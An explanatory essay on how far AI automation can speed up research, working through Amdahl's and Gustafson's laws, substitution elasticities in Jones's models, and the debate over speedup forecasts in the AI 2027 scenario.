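# Bottlenecks and diminishing returns in research: how far automation can speed up science and engineering

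## What sets the pace of research

Research is the organised search for new knowledge, products and methods. Machines have done part of this work for centuries. Telescopes took over much of the looking, and computers took over nearly all of the arithmetic. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the thinking too, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, searching the literature, proposing hypotheses and writing code for experiments. Informed people disagree about how much faster a research field would move if AI came to do most of the thinking, with estimates ranging from about 1.5 times to several hundred times.

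Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds aviation back, so even perfect AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers at AI companies expect more in their own field. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine each person at their company replaced by 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. With 900 times as much thinking, the five expected AI progress to be perhaps 2 to 20 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated that AI software would progress at 25 times the human-only pace once AI systems can do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies, and at 250 times once the systems are vastly better than that researcher. They concede that the model behind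 these numbers relied heavily on intuition, and they have since replaced it.

Some of the spread comes from the method of guessing. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 25 in three ways. When they listed every separate gain they could think of (fewer bugs, smaller experiments, better choice of experiments and so on) and multiplied the gains together, they got 417, which they rejected as too high. Two estimates based on surveys of researchers gave 26 and 24. There was a similar but smaller gap among the five interviewees, whose answers about separate gains multiplied to 14 on average, while their direct answers about the overall pace averaged 5. This is probably because the gains overlap. For example, stopping a doomed experiment early and never starting it save the same machine time, so multiplying the two gains counts that saving twice.

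Most of the disagreement, though, comes from different assumptions about which steps will be left to humans, what will stay scarce, and what will speed up.

### From a question to a result

In a research project, someone chooses a question, designs a way to answer it, builds the apparatus or writes the code, runs the experiment and analyses the results. Other people then check the work, and often a regulator or customer has to accept it before anyone can use it. Real projects often return to earlier stages, but it is useful to separate the stages because AI helps with some much more than others. Each stage also uses a different mix of people, machines, materials, computing power and waiting time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) assumes that about two thirds of research and development spending goes to people. Much of the rest pays for buildings and materials,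 which software can't replace.

The share of research time spent waiting varies enormously between fields. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists the waits in biomedical research, few of which involve much thinking: 12 to 18 months from a grant application to the money, many months to breed mice with the right genes, years to recruit patients, and more months to get ethics approvals and find reviewers for the paper. In AI research, by contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe teams that each train one small trial model a week and spend the days in between writing and debugging code, so AI can do a far larger part of the cycle.

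Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, calculate a research team's productivity by multiplying its productivity at four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate solution and testing it. The formula correctly implies that a team that fails completely at one stage produces nothing. It also implies that a tenfold gain in design makes the whole team ten times as productive however slow testing stays, which cannot hold for large gains. A team that already has more candidate drugs than it can test gets very little from additional ones. One of the four factors is also the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, which cannot rise above one.

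Six terms help to keep the discussion straight, and all of them have household versions.

- **Latency and throughput.** Latency is how long one project or experiment takes; throughput is how many are finished per month or year. A bigger post van carries more letters, and none of them arrives any sooner.
- **Serial step.** This is a step that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. The second coat of paint waits for the first to dry, and three more painters do not dry it.
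- **Bottleneck.** This is the step or input whose scarcity sets the pace of the whole. The picture in *How AI could slow scientific progress* is a highway with a toll booth: extra lanes do nothing for the queue.
- **Research effort.** This is the quantity of input, counted in researchers or in spending divided by researchers' wages. A household that spends 1,200 dollars on painters at 200 dollars a day buys six painter-days. If the wage doubles, the same money buys three.
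- **Research productivity.** This is the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the research effort that produced it. Suppose someone learning to type practises an hour a day and goes from 20 to 22 words a minute in a month, a gain of 10%. Later the same learner needs two hours a day to go from 60 to 66. That is again 10%, for twice the effort, so productivity has halved.

In the typing example, the learner gained two words a minute per daily hour of practice at first and three later on, so by that measure practice became more productive. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in research. In semiconductors, productivity falls on the growth-rate definition even though each researcher now adds more in absolute terms. They call this definition demanding, but keep it because the existing literature uses it.

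Latency, the wait for a result, and throughput, the number of experiments run in a given time, can improve separately, and scientists want both to improve. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a report on automated laboratories, the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder says that someone who waits three months for an answer loses interest in the question, and that people who get rapid answers ask different questions. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, complains that 90% of attempts fail. One of his remedies is to accept the failure rate and increase throughput by running many more experiments.

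### Four limits that people confuse

The share of a project's time spent on steps that AI does not speed up limits the overall speedup, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline. If AI did that part 100 times faster, the project would get less than 5% shorter, because the other 95% would take as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same reasoning to AI research. They suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times faster and conclude that research as a whole would go about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and discuss what to try next.

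*Inputs that cannot replace each other.* A field can automate every thinking step and still run short of another input. The interviewees in the Forethought study considered an imagined company with no human tasks left, and most still named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Having more minds to think of tests does not increase experiment compute, the computing power that an AI laboratory uses to test ideas. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that hires more pilots after it has run out of planes. How much such a shortage slows research depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

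Crowding slows research when many researchers work at the same time and repeat each other's work, get in each other's way, or wait for the same result. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many parallel workers would produce about 3 times the progress, with a range from 1.5 to 6. They also assume that experiment compute is the bottleneck, so their estimate combines the effects of crowding and a scarce input. Estimates of crowding often mix the two, and a reader who then subtracts a further penalty for scarce computing power counts the scarcity twice.

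*Rising difficulty.* People tend to make the easier discoveries first. The same percentage improvement may therefore take more work later, even if every step is automated, every input is plentiful and nobody duplicates work.

Jones shows how much the pace of research depends on the range of tasks AI takes over, even when it is infinitely good at them. He divides research into tasks and gives a laboratory a fixed budget, a third of which initially goes to things other than people. If AI takes over half of that non-human work, research advances 1.44 times as fast. If it takes over all of it, research advances 2.25 times as fast. The figure rises to 4 if AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 if it also takes over nine tenths of them.

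In each case, the speedup is one divided by the square of the fraction of the budget that AI leaves untouched. Those fractions are 5/6, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/15. The fraction enters once because less work remains, and again because the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on that work. The square depends on how strongly Jones assumes the tasks hold each other back (he uses the averaging rule that underlies Amdahl's law), and a milder assumption would give larger speedups. Still, two people who agree about how clever AI will become can estimate speedups of 2 and 225 if one thinks laboratories will keep most of their human tasks and the other does not.

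Unautomated steps, scarce inputs and crowding all limit speed at a given moment. Rising difficulty acts over time, and a standard growth equation shows the difference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Written for the growth rate, it is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where A is the level of the technology, Ȧ is how fast that level rises, and L is research effort. The parallelization exponent λ describes crowding: doubling the effort multiplies progress by 2 to the power λ. The difficulty exponent β describes how much harder each further proportional gain becomes as A rises. Unautomated steps and scarce inputs do not have a symbol of their own here. They hold down the effort that AI can effectively add to L.

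Suppose that λ = 0.5 and β = 1 (made-up values), and that a technology is improving by 10% a year when research effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. Growth jumps to about 32% a year, a speedup of 3.2 rather than 10 because of crowding. Growth then falls, and after about seven years it is back at 10%, with the technology 3.2 times as good as at the start. Without the extra effort, growth would have fallen to about 6% by then, so the speedup is now 1.7. Someone who measures the speedup in the first month will therefore get a higher number than someone who measures it in the seventh year.

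For fields where people track proportional growth, such as computer chips or income per head, Jones expects the same fading effect, with a surge in AI capability doing more at the start than later. Limits on how fast research can go at a given moment can instead loosen over time. Amodei argues that greater intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around them, for example by inventing a cell culture that replaces a slow animal experiment, though physical laws remain fixed. A forecast therefore needs to state when a speedup applies as well as how large it is, and many of the quoted forecasts give no date.

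### A faster project, a faster field, a faster economy

Blekhman collects examples of the most troublesome kind of claim. The makers of Kosmos, an AI system for research, say it does six months of research in a day, a figure based on early users' estimates. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-predicting system AlphaFold, has compared its output to a billion years of doctoral students' time. Both claims are about the labour a task would otherwise have taken. They don't show how much sooner a project finished, let alone how much faster biology advanced.

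Speeding up one project does not necessarily speed up its field. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a company that normally gives its most important team 20% of its computing power. With AI doing the coding, the company could give that team all of it and make the team about 5 times faster, but the other teams would have none. The field gains only to the extent that the favoured project mattered more than the ones that stopped, and the two forecasters put that gain at a factor of 1.5 to 3. A field can also speed up without any single experiment getting faster, as might happen if Ringeisen's institute ran ten times as many experiments side by side. Amodei's guess that powerful AI could speed up biology about tenfold relies on his view that a great many experiments can run in parallel, even though they have a latency nobody can remove.

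Even within one field, the figure depends on what people count as progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the Forethought interviews, where the average answer was about 5 for the pace of AI progress overall. They doubled it because they wanted progress in software alone and attribute about half of recent progress to growing computing power. They then multiplied by 2.5, to roughly 25, because their imagined AI systems were all as good as the best researcher, while the interviewees had pictured copies of ordinary colleagues. Both numbers are based on answers from the same five people, so the fivefold difference reflects these adjustments rather than a disagreement.

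More of the speedup is lost between a single field and the wider economy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Cheap solar cells, for example, do not make up for a shortage of housing. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might become very good at the narrow job of improving AI, and so speed up their own field, without becoming much better at the broad range of work that the rest of the economy needs. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also distinguishes faster AI progress from its effects on the wider economy. It says that a threefold acceleration in AI progress might be a sign of transformed research productivity, which could then spread to other industries.

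Economists' low figures mostly concern this last level. Agrawal and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add at most 0.9% to total output over ten years, and a model by Chad Jones and Tonetti in which output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% after 40. Acemoglu leaves out changes to how science is done because he does not expect large ones within ten years. His figure therefore does not contradict a tenfold speedup in some branch of biology.

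Even a small speedup in the growth of a whole economy can make a large difference over time, because growth compounds. Benjamin Jones considers an economy whose productivity grows by 1.8% a year and supposes that AI raises this to 2.6%, a speedup of 1.44 times. Over 150 years, living standards would rise about 50-fold at the faster rate, compared with about 15-fold at the slower one.

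## Steps that are not sped up: Amdahl's law applied to a research project

Amdahl's law began as an argument about how to build computers. In the 1960s many engineers expected the next large gains to come from connecting several processors and dividing each calculation among them. Gene Amdahl, who worked at IBM, thought they were neglecting work that could not be divided. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions in everyday computing were housekeeping (managing data rather than calculating with it), a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping also seemed to consist of steps that had to run one after another, so extra processors would not shorten it.

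Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit parallel computers to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. If housekeeping still takes 20 minutes of a job that originally lasted 100, the job can't run more than five times as fast, however quickly the machine does the rest.

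His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few lines. Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share p of that time goes to steps that become s times faster, so those steps now take p/s. The other steps still take 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). In Amdahl's case s was the number of processors, but the arithmetic is the same if the steps go faster because an AI system does them.

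### A project of 100 weeks

A hypothetical research project takes 100 weeks: 40 of thinking, coding and analysis, 40 of running experiments, and 20 of waiting for deliveries, approvals and reviewers. The table shows how much sooner the result arrives with various improvements.

| Change | Thinking, coding, analysis | Experiments | Waiting | Total weeks | Speedup of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
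| None | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 4 | 40 | 20 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Thinking 10 times faster, experiments twice as fast | 4 | 20 | 20 | 44 | 2.27 |
| Thinking and experiments take no time | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Making thinking ten times faster saves 36 weeks, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only four more. After the tenfold gain, experiments are the main bottleneck, taking 40 of the remaining 64 weeks. Speeding them up therefore helps more than it did before. Halving the experiment time would have made the original project 1.25 times faster, but it makes the project with fast thinking 1.45 times faster. Experiments and waiting then take 20 weeks each. A tenfold speedup of the whole project would mean finishing it in 10 weeks, so the laboratory would first have to cut the time it spends waiting on paperwork.

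The formula gives much larger speedups for fields that consist mostly of thinking. Duraisamy guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics. That gives a speedup of about 10, compared with Duraisamy's guess of 1.4 for aviation.

### More work in the same time

The best-known reply to Amdahl came from John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) described tests on a machine with 1,024 processors. For a machine that size, Amdahl's formula gives a 91-fold speedup if 1% of a job stays serial, but only a 24-fold speedup if 4% does. Gustafson's three physics simulations had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which the formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but he reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

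Gustafson got these numbers by letting the problem grow with the machine. Scientists who get a faster computer rarely rerun the old calculation and go home early. They choose a finer grid or simulate more time steps, until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would have needed for the larger job. If q is the share of time that the fast machine spends on the sped-up part, then

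$$\text{scaled speedup} = (1-q) + q \times s$$

With q = 0.4 and s = 10, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. In the 100-week project, the team still spends 40 weeks thinking, but now does as much thinking as used to take 400 weeks. Adding the 60 weeks of experiments and waiting gives 460 weeks of old-style work in 100 weeks.

The share q is the share of time spent thinking after the speedup. In the fixed project with tenfold faster thinking, thinking takes up only 4 of 64 weeks, or about 6%. The figure of 4.6 assumes that the team finds enough extra thinking to do to fill 40 weeks again. The two formulas agree for this enlarged job. At the original speed, thinking would make up 400 of its 460 weeks, or 87%, and Amdahl's formula with p = 0.87 and s = 10 also gives 4.6.

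But the figure of 4.6 measures work, and progress may be much smaller. The team has ten times as many ideas, designs and analyses as before, but the same number of experiments. Suppose that one idea in ten is right and that the team can test ten ideas a year. When it had only ten ideas a year, it expected one success. With 100 ideas and no way to tell the good ones in advance, it still tests ten and still expects one success. If it can screen ideas well enough to double its hit rate, it expects two. With perfect judgement it would get ten, because it would test only the ten good ideas among the 100. So in a field that relies on experiments, the value of extra thinking depends largely on how well the thinker can predict results.

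AI systems are not yet very good at ranking scientific hypotheses. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a test of language models on this task. The best method beat simply asking a model to judge, but it was far from reliable, and the test used hypotheses that scientists had already published.

Where a computer can check a result by itself, extra ideas lead to progress much more directly. One example is the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of connections and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. A computer can check a proposed network exactly. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, in 80 of the 126 cases that mathematicians track in a shared table. He cautions that the records for earlier years are incomplete and that the count does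 not prove AI caused the surge.

Even in mathematics, not all checking is that easy. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after being given about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them, but the others may contain errors. DeBardeleben argues that the slow part is now formalising, reviewing and correcting such results and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics. Mathematicians have thus gained a large speedup of Gustafson's kind in producing results, but now have a backlog of results to check and absorb.

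*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up according to how well they remove bottlenecks in checking, with formal and theoretical subjects going first. The early evidence fits this only partly. METR's *Q* (2026), a study of how much public discoveries have accelerated, found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat, while the discovery of better optimisations showed no dramatic change. Optimisations are often easy to check too, so easy checking is probably not enough on its own. AI companies may also have made discoveries they have not published.

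### What the formula takes for granted

Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps come one after another. If they overlap, the speedup can be smaller than the formula predicts. Suppose the team in the 100-week example does half its thinking while experiments are running. The project then takes 80 weeks, and infinitely fast thinking cuts it to 60. The speedup is 1.33 rather than 1.67, because half of the thinking was not delaying the project.

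Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers can't replace slow work with more of the fast work. Newman, a software engineer, discussed an example on a web forum in which researchers divide their time equally between two lines of research that contribute equally to progress. AI makes the first line 30 times faster and is useless for the second. If the researchers keep doing equal amounts of both, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.9. If progress on one line is as good as progress on the other, they can move everyone to the first, and overall progress could be more than 10 times faster, depending on how quickly returns diminish. Most real cases fall between these two. A good simulation, for instance, can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them, but its makers still need measurements to know where to trust it. Economists have a more general formula that covers all of these cases.

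The formula also assumes a fixed list of steps, but people change how they work when some steps become faster. A commenter on the same forum imagined evolution objecting that humans could never build a flying machine within a thousand years, since evolution needs millions. Humans managed it by using only methods that work within years. Similarly, a very capable AI might avoid slow experiments. The comparison shows that slow steps are not always necessary, but it does not show which steps an AI could skip in a drug trial, for example. New methods can also add steps, such as checking the AI's output.

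Even when the steps stay the same, their shares of the time can change. Amdahl remarked that designers of single processors had overcome one obstacle after another, though it was always hard to see in advance how they would. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly says that the tools for dividing work among many researchers and combining their results have improved over time. Work that must be done serially today may not have to be later. The formula is most reliable for a project that is about to start with known methods, and less so for a whole field over twenty years.

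### The dispute over AI 2027

These assumptions were central to an argument about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario includes the forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, in which AI software progresses 5 times as fast as with humans alone once AI can do all the coding, and 2,000 times as fast once AI is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. They estimated that humans alone would need more than a century to get from the first of these systems to the second. With AI doing the research, their central estimate was about one year, although their 80% range extended past 2100.

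Steve Newman, best known for the program that became Google Docs, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require almost all of the work to be accelerated. By Amdahl's formula, a 25-fold speedup requires that less than 4% of the work stay at human speed, and a 2,000-fold speedup requires less than 0.05%. AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, testing safety and managing training runs as well as doing experiments, and Newman expected some of these activities to take longer to automate than others.

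The scenario had anticipated part of this. It described an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but does nothing to speed up coding and running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's formula would allow a speedup of at most 2, but the scenario argued that progress could still more than double because the experiments would be so much better chosen. The argument is sound within limits, as the example of the ten tests a year shows. Newman answered that research involves many different activities, and that a gain in one does not multiply overall progress by the same amount. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

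One commenter used the law to argue that AI could greatly speed up research. In the commenter's example, AI research consists of 200 activities, of which 199 would take humans one year each and one would take them 100 years. An AI that is half as good as humans at some of the 199 but 100 times better at the slow one could finish in two years. Newman replied that human AI research does not depend on a single, highly serial task of this kind, and challenged the commenter to name one. He described Amdahl's law as a bit of mathematics combined with long experience of how complex systems break down into parts.

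In Newman's own version of the example, AI becomes vastly better than humans at 150 of the activities and moderately better at 40, but is little help with the other 10. If each of those 10 makes up at least 0.1% of the work, together they make up at least 1%, and progress can be at most 100 times faster. This version seems more realistic, though it depends on AI barely speeding up some activities.

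Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to Newman's argument that the scenario's milestones rule out such activities by definition. To count as a superhuman researcher, an AI must outdo human researchers at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, and work 30 times as fast as they do. Another comment noted that in Newman's example, an AI merely as good as humans at the 10 stubborn activities would still do them 30 times faster, raising the cap from 100 to 3,000. Any tighter limit would then have to come from something other than human tasks, such as the supply of computing power for experiments.

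Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone, but said he might now expect the milestones themselves to take longer, since an AI would have to be good at so many things to reach them. He still doubted that speedups of this size were possible with nearly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts, though he acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

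Greenblatt's point is correct, but defining such an AI doesn't establish when it will exist. Until it exists, AI will have weak spots, and Amdahl's law applies to the work that people still have to do because of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves apply the law this way to the stage at which AI does only the coding.

### The novelty bottleneck

Newman was concerned with whole activities that AI cannot do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, looks instead for a part of every task that stays with people. Liang's model treats a task as a series of E decisions. In a share ν of them (the Greek letter nu), the AI cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also has to check the AI's output, correct its mistakes and break the task into suitable pieces. Liang assumes that each of these costs grows in proportion to the size of the task, so that total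 human effort H is

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d) \times E$$

where the three c's are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work.

Suppose that 10% of decisions are new to the AI, that checking takes a twentieth of a unit of human effort per decision, and that the other two terms are zero. A task of 1,000 decisions then takes 150 units of human effort, and a task of 2,000 takes 300. A better AI might reduce the 150 to 60, but doubling the task would still double the effort. In the model, human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms fall to zero.

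Checking might grow in this way because errors accumulate over many steps. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. For each stretch of work between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being right, people have to check about every 4 steps at 95% reliability and about every 22 steps at 99%. The more reliable system needs far fewer checks, but with either system, a task twice as long needs twice as many.

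All of this is theoretical, and Liang describes the equation as essentially bookkeeping, because the assumptions already contain the result that effort grows in proportion to the task. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they illustrate the model rather than test it. In one comparison, where 30% of the decisions were new, a more capable agent that could correct itself reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, but effort still grew in proportion to the task, as the assumptions require. Liang also cites studies of real programmers, mostly with tools from 2025. These studies are consistent with the model, but as Liang reports them, none measured whether doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort.

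The model is also less informative about the pace of research than its name suggests. The share of new decisions corresponds to 1 − p in Amdahl's formula, so a 10% share caps the speedup at 10 and a 1% share at 100. Human effort is proportional to the size of the task in both cases. Liang argues that a 10% share of serial insight would explain why Amodei expects AI to compress a century of biology into 5 to 10 years, rather than 5 to 10 months. But the 10% is an assumption, and it accounts only for the 10-year figure, because compressing a century into five years would need a speedup of 20.

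Liang describes ways the model could fail. Tests and formal proofs can reduce the work of checking to almost nothing, and one general instruction can settle many smaller decisions. An AI might also learn what the person wants while it works. If the chance that a decision is new were inversely proportional to the number already made, doubling a long task would add only a small, fixed amount of specification. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to be proved wrong, but as of March 2026 knew of no system that could do it.

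## Inputs that cannot replace each other

A laboratory with one slow step can sometimes work around it by doing more of something else. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. At one extreme, if a café buys the same milk from two dairies and one closes, extra milk from the other makes up for it completely, so σ is infinite. At the other, a shoe factory that makes ten times as many left shoes but no more right shoes has no extra pairs to sell, so σ is zero.

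In between, σ describes how buyers respond to prices. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers who want the most output for their money use about σ% more of it relative to the other. If an input's relative price falls to a quarter of what it was and σ = 0.5, a laboratory doubles its use of that input relative to other inputs, so its relative spending on it halves. With σ = 2, relative use rises 16-fold and relative spending quadruples.

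When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, spending shifts towards the input that is getting cheaper, which can take over more and more of the work. When it is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever has not improved, and the scarce input caps output. Some economists call an essential task in the second case a weak link. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives radiology as an example. (He is the Chad Jones of the growth model with Tonetti, not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research budgets.) In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

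### An average that leans towards the worst task

Benjamin Jones treats research output as an average of many tasks. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the amounts that a laboratory gets done at each of n equally important tasks, its output R is

$$R = \left(\frac{r_1^{\theta} + r_2^{\theta} + \dots + r_n^{\theta}}{n}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The number θ (theta) determines the kind of average. When θ = 1, it is the ordinary average, and a very good result on one task makes up for a poor result on another. As θ falls, the worst tasks count for more. The table shows the average of two tasks when one stays at 1 and the other improves.

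| σ | θ | Kind of average | Tasks at 1 and 10 | Tasks at 1 and 100 | Tasks at 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | ordinary | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | geometric | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2/3 | −0.5 | (no common name) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | harmonic | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | minus infinity | the lower of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jones (2026) thinks that research output is close to a harmonic average of its inputs. In a public talk, *AI in Research & Development*, he compares an exam with a rocket. A student's mark is an ordinary average, so 98% is excellent, but a rocket in which 2% of the parts fail may not fly at all. He concludes that AI's test scores, which are also ordinary averages, can make it look more useful for research than it is.

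However, if one failed part ruins the whole rocket, that shows only that σ is at most 1, and it could be exactly 1. In the table's row for σ = 1, the average also falls to zero when one task does, but it has no upper limit as the other task improves, so a task can be essential without limiting progress.

### Unlimited AI on a fixed budget

In Jones's model a laboratory has a fixed budget. It gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever gets more done per dollar, and then divides its money among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. Suppose that AI becomes m times better at tasks that take a share s of spending. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

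$$\left(1 - s + s \times m^{-(1-\sigma)}\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones usually sets s at one third, the share of research spending that does not go to people. With σ = 0.5, AI that is ten times better at those tasks speeds up progress 1.68 times, and AI that is 100 times better speeds it up 2.04 times, close to the limit of 2.25 for infinitely good AI. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, s is one sixth and the limit is 1.44. The gains shrink because the improved tasks take up a shrinking share of the budget. At the start, machines take a third of the money, so a 1% improvement in them speeds up progress by a third of 1%. Once they are four times better, they take only a fifth of the money, and another 1% improvement speeds up progress by a fifth of 1%.

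For a share of one third, Amdahl's law gives a maximum of 1.5 rather than 2.25 because it leaves out the money that a laboratory saves and can spend again. Suppose a laboratory spends 300,000 dollars a year on machine tasks and 600,000 on everything else, and AI makes the machine tasks free and unlimited. If the laboratory handed back the 300,000 dollars, its progress would be 1.5 times as fast as before, which is the maximum under Amdahl's law. But if it keeps the money and spends all 900,000 dollars on the remaining tasks, it can do 1.5 times as much of each of them, so its progress is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast as before.

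This second factor of 1.5 depends on being able to buy more of the remaining work at the old price. Jones assumes that wages and prices stay the same because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, which can hire 50% more experimenters. But if every laboratory in a field tries to do this in the same year, they will mostly bid up the wages of existing experimenters, and the speedup will fall back towards 1.5 until universities have trained more.

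The extra money pays for more experiments in parallel, but it doesn't shorten a serial step. A funder of many projects may therefore get 2.25 times as many results in the same time, but any one project should still finish only 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

### Automating people's tasks

Much larger speedups are possible if AI takes over work that people do now. Let q be the share of today's human tasks that stay with people. If AI is infinitely good at everything else, the speedup is at most

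$$\left(q \times (1-s)\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, this equals 1/(2q/3)², which gives Jones's figures of 4 when AI takes over a quarter of human tasks and 225 when it takes over nine tenths.

Jones asks what a tenfold speedup would require. He chose tenfold because some people define transformative AI as AI with an effect like that of the industrial revolution, which made economic growth roughly 10 to 20 times faster. The cap reaches 10 only if two thirds of q is at most 1/√10, or about 0.316. So q can be at most 0.47, and AI has to take over at least about 53% of human tasks. Automating exactly half of them gives a cap of 9. In this model, Amodei's imagined data centre of millions of geniuses could not make research ten times faster if more than about half of what researchers now do needs a body or a laboratory bench.

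At the threshold, machines have to be infinitely productive, but the required productivity falls sharply just beyond it. By Jones's figures, a tenfold speedup requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's research machines if AI takes over 60% of human tasks, and about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. These figures assume that machines already do half of all research tasks. Under the same assumptions, the formula gives about 4.4 times at 100%.

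Automating more tasks without improving the machines speeds up research less. In this example, machines do half of the tasks for a third of the money, which implies they are four times as cost-effective as people at those tasks. If machines with only that advantage took over every remaining human task, research would speed up 2.25 times. If the machines cost as much as people for the same work in the remaining tasks, taking them over would not speed up research at all.

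All these results depend heavily on σ. The next table shows what Jones's formula gives for other values of σ, again assuming that a third of spending is on machine tasks and that AI is infinitely good.

| σ | Cap if AI takes over no human tasks | 25% of them | 50% | 90% | Share AI must take over for a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 37 | 73% |
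| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 225 | 53% |
| 2/3 | 3.4 | 8 | 27 | 3,375 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 32 | 243 | about 760,000 | 5% |

In the top row, where every task has to keep pace with every other, the caps are those of Amdahl's law with shares of money in place of shares of time. Further down, they become absurdly high. Nobody expects research to go 760,000 times faster because AI has taken over nine tenths of it. This could mean that σ must be lower than 0.8, or that a formula that assumes infinitely good machines shouldn't carry much weight. Either way, an error of 0.2 or 0.3 in σ makes more difference than most disagreements about how clever AI will become, so it matters where the value of 0.5 comes from.

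### Evidence from research teams

The main source is *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They scored individual scientists and inventors using citations to the many papers and patents each had worked on, alone or with others. They then tested which kind of average of the members' scores best predicted how often others cited a team's work. If the ordinary average predicted best, a strong member could make up for a weak one, but if a lower average did, the weaker member held the team back.

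They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ appeared to be below zero in all of them, which means that σ was below 1, and that the median field had a θ of about −1, or σ = 0.5. A θ of −1 corresponds to a harmonic average. If two team members have scores of 10 and 2, their harmonic average is 3.3, compared with an ordinary average of 6. Replacing the stronger member with someone who scores 100 raises the harmonic average only to 3.9, while replacing the weaker one with someone who scores 4 raises it to 5.7.

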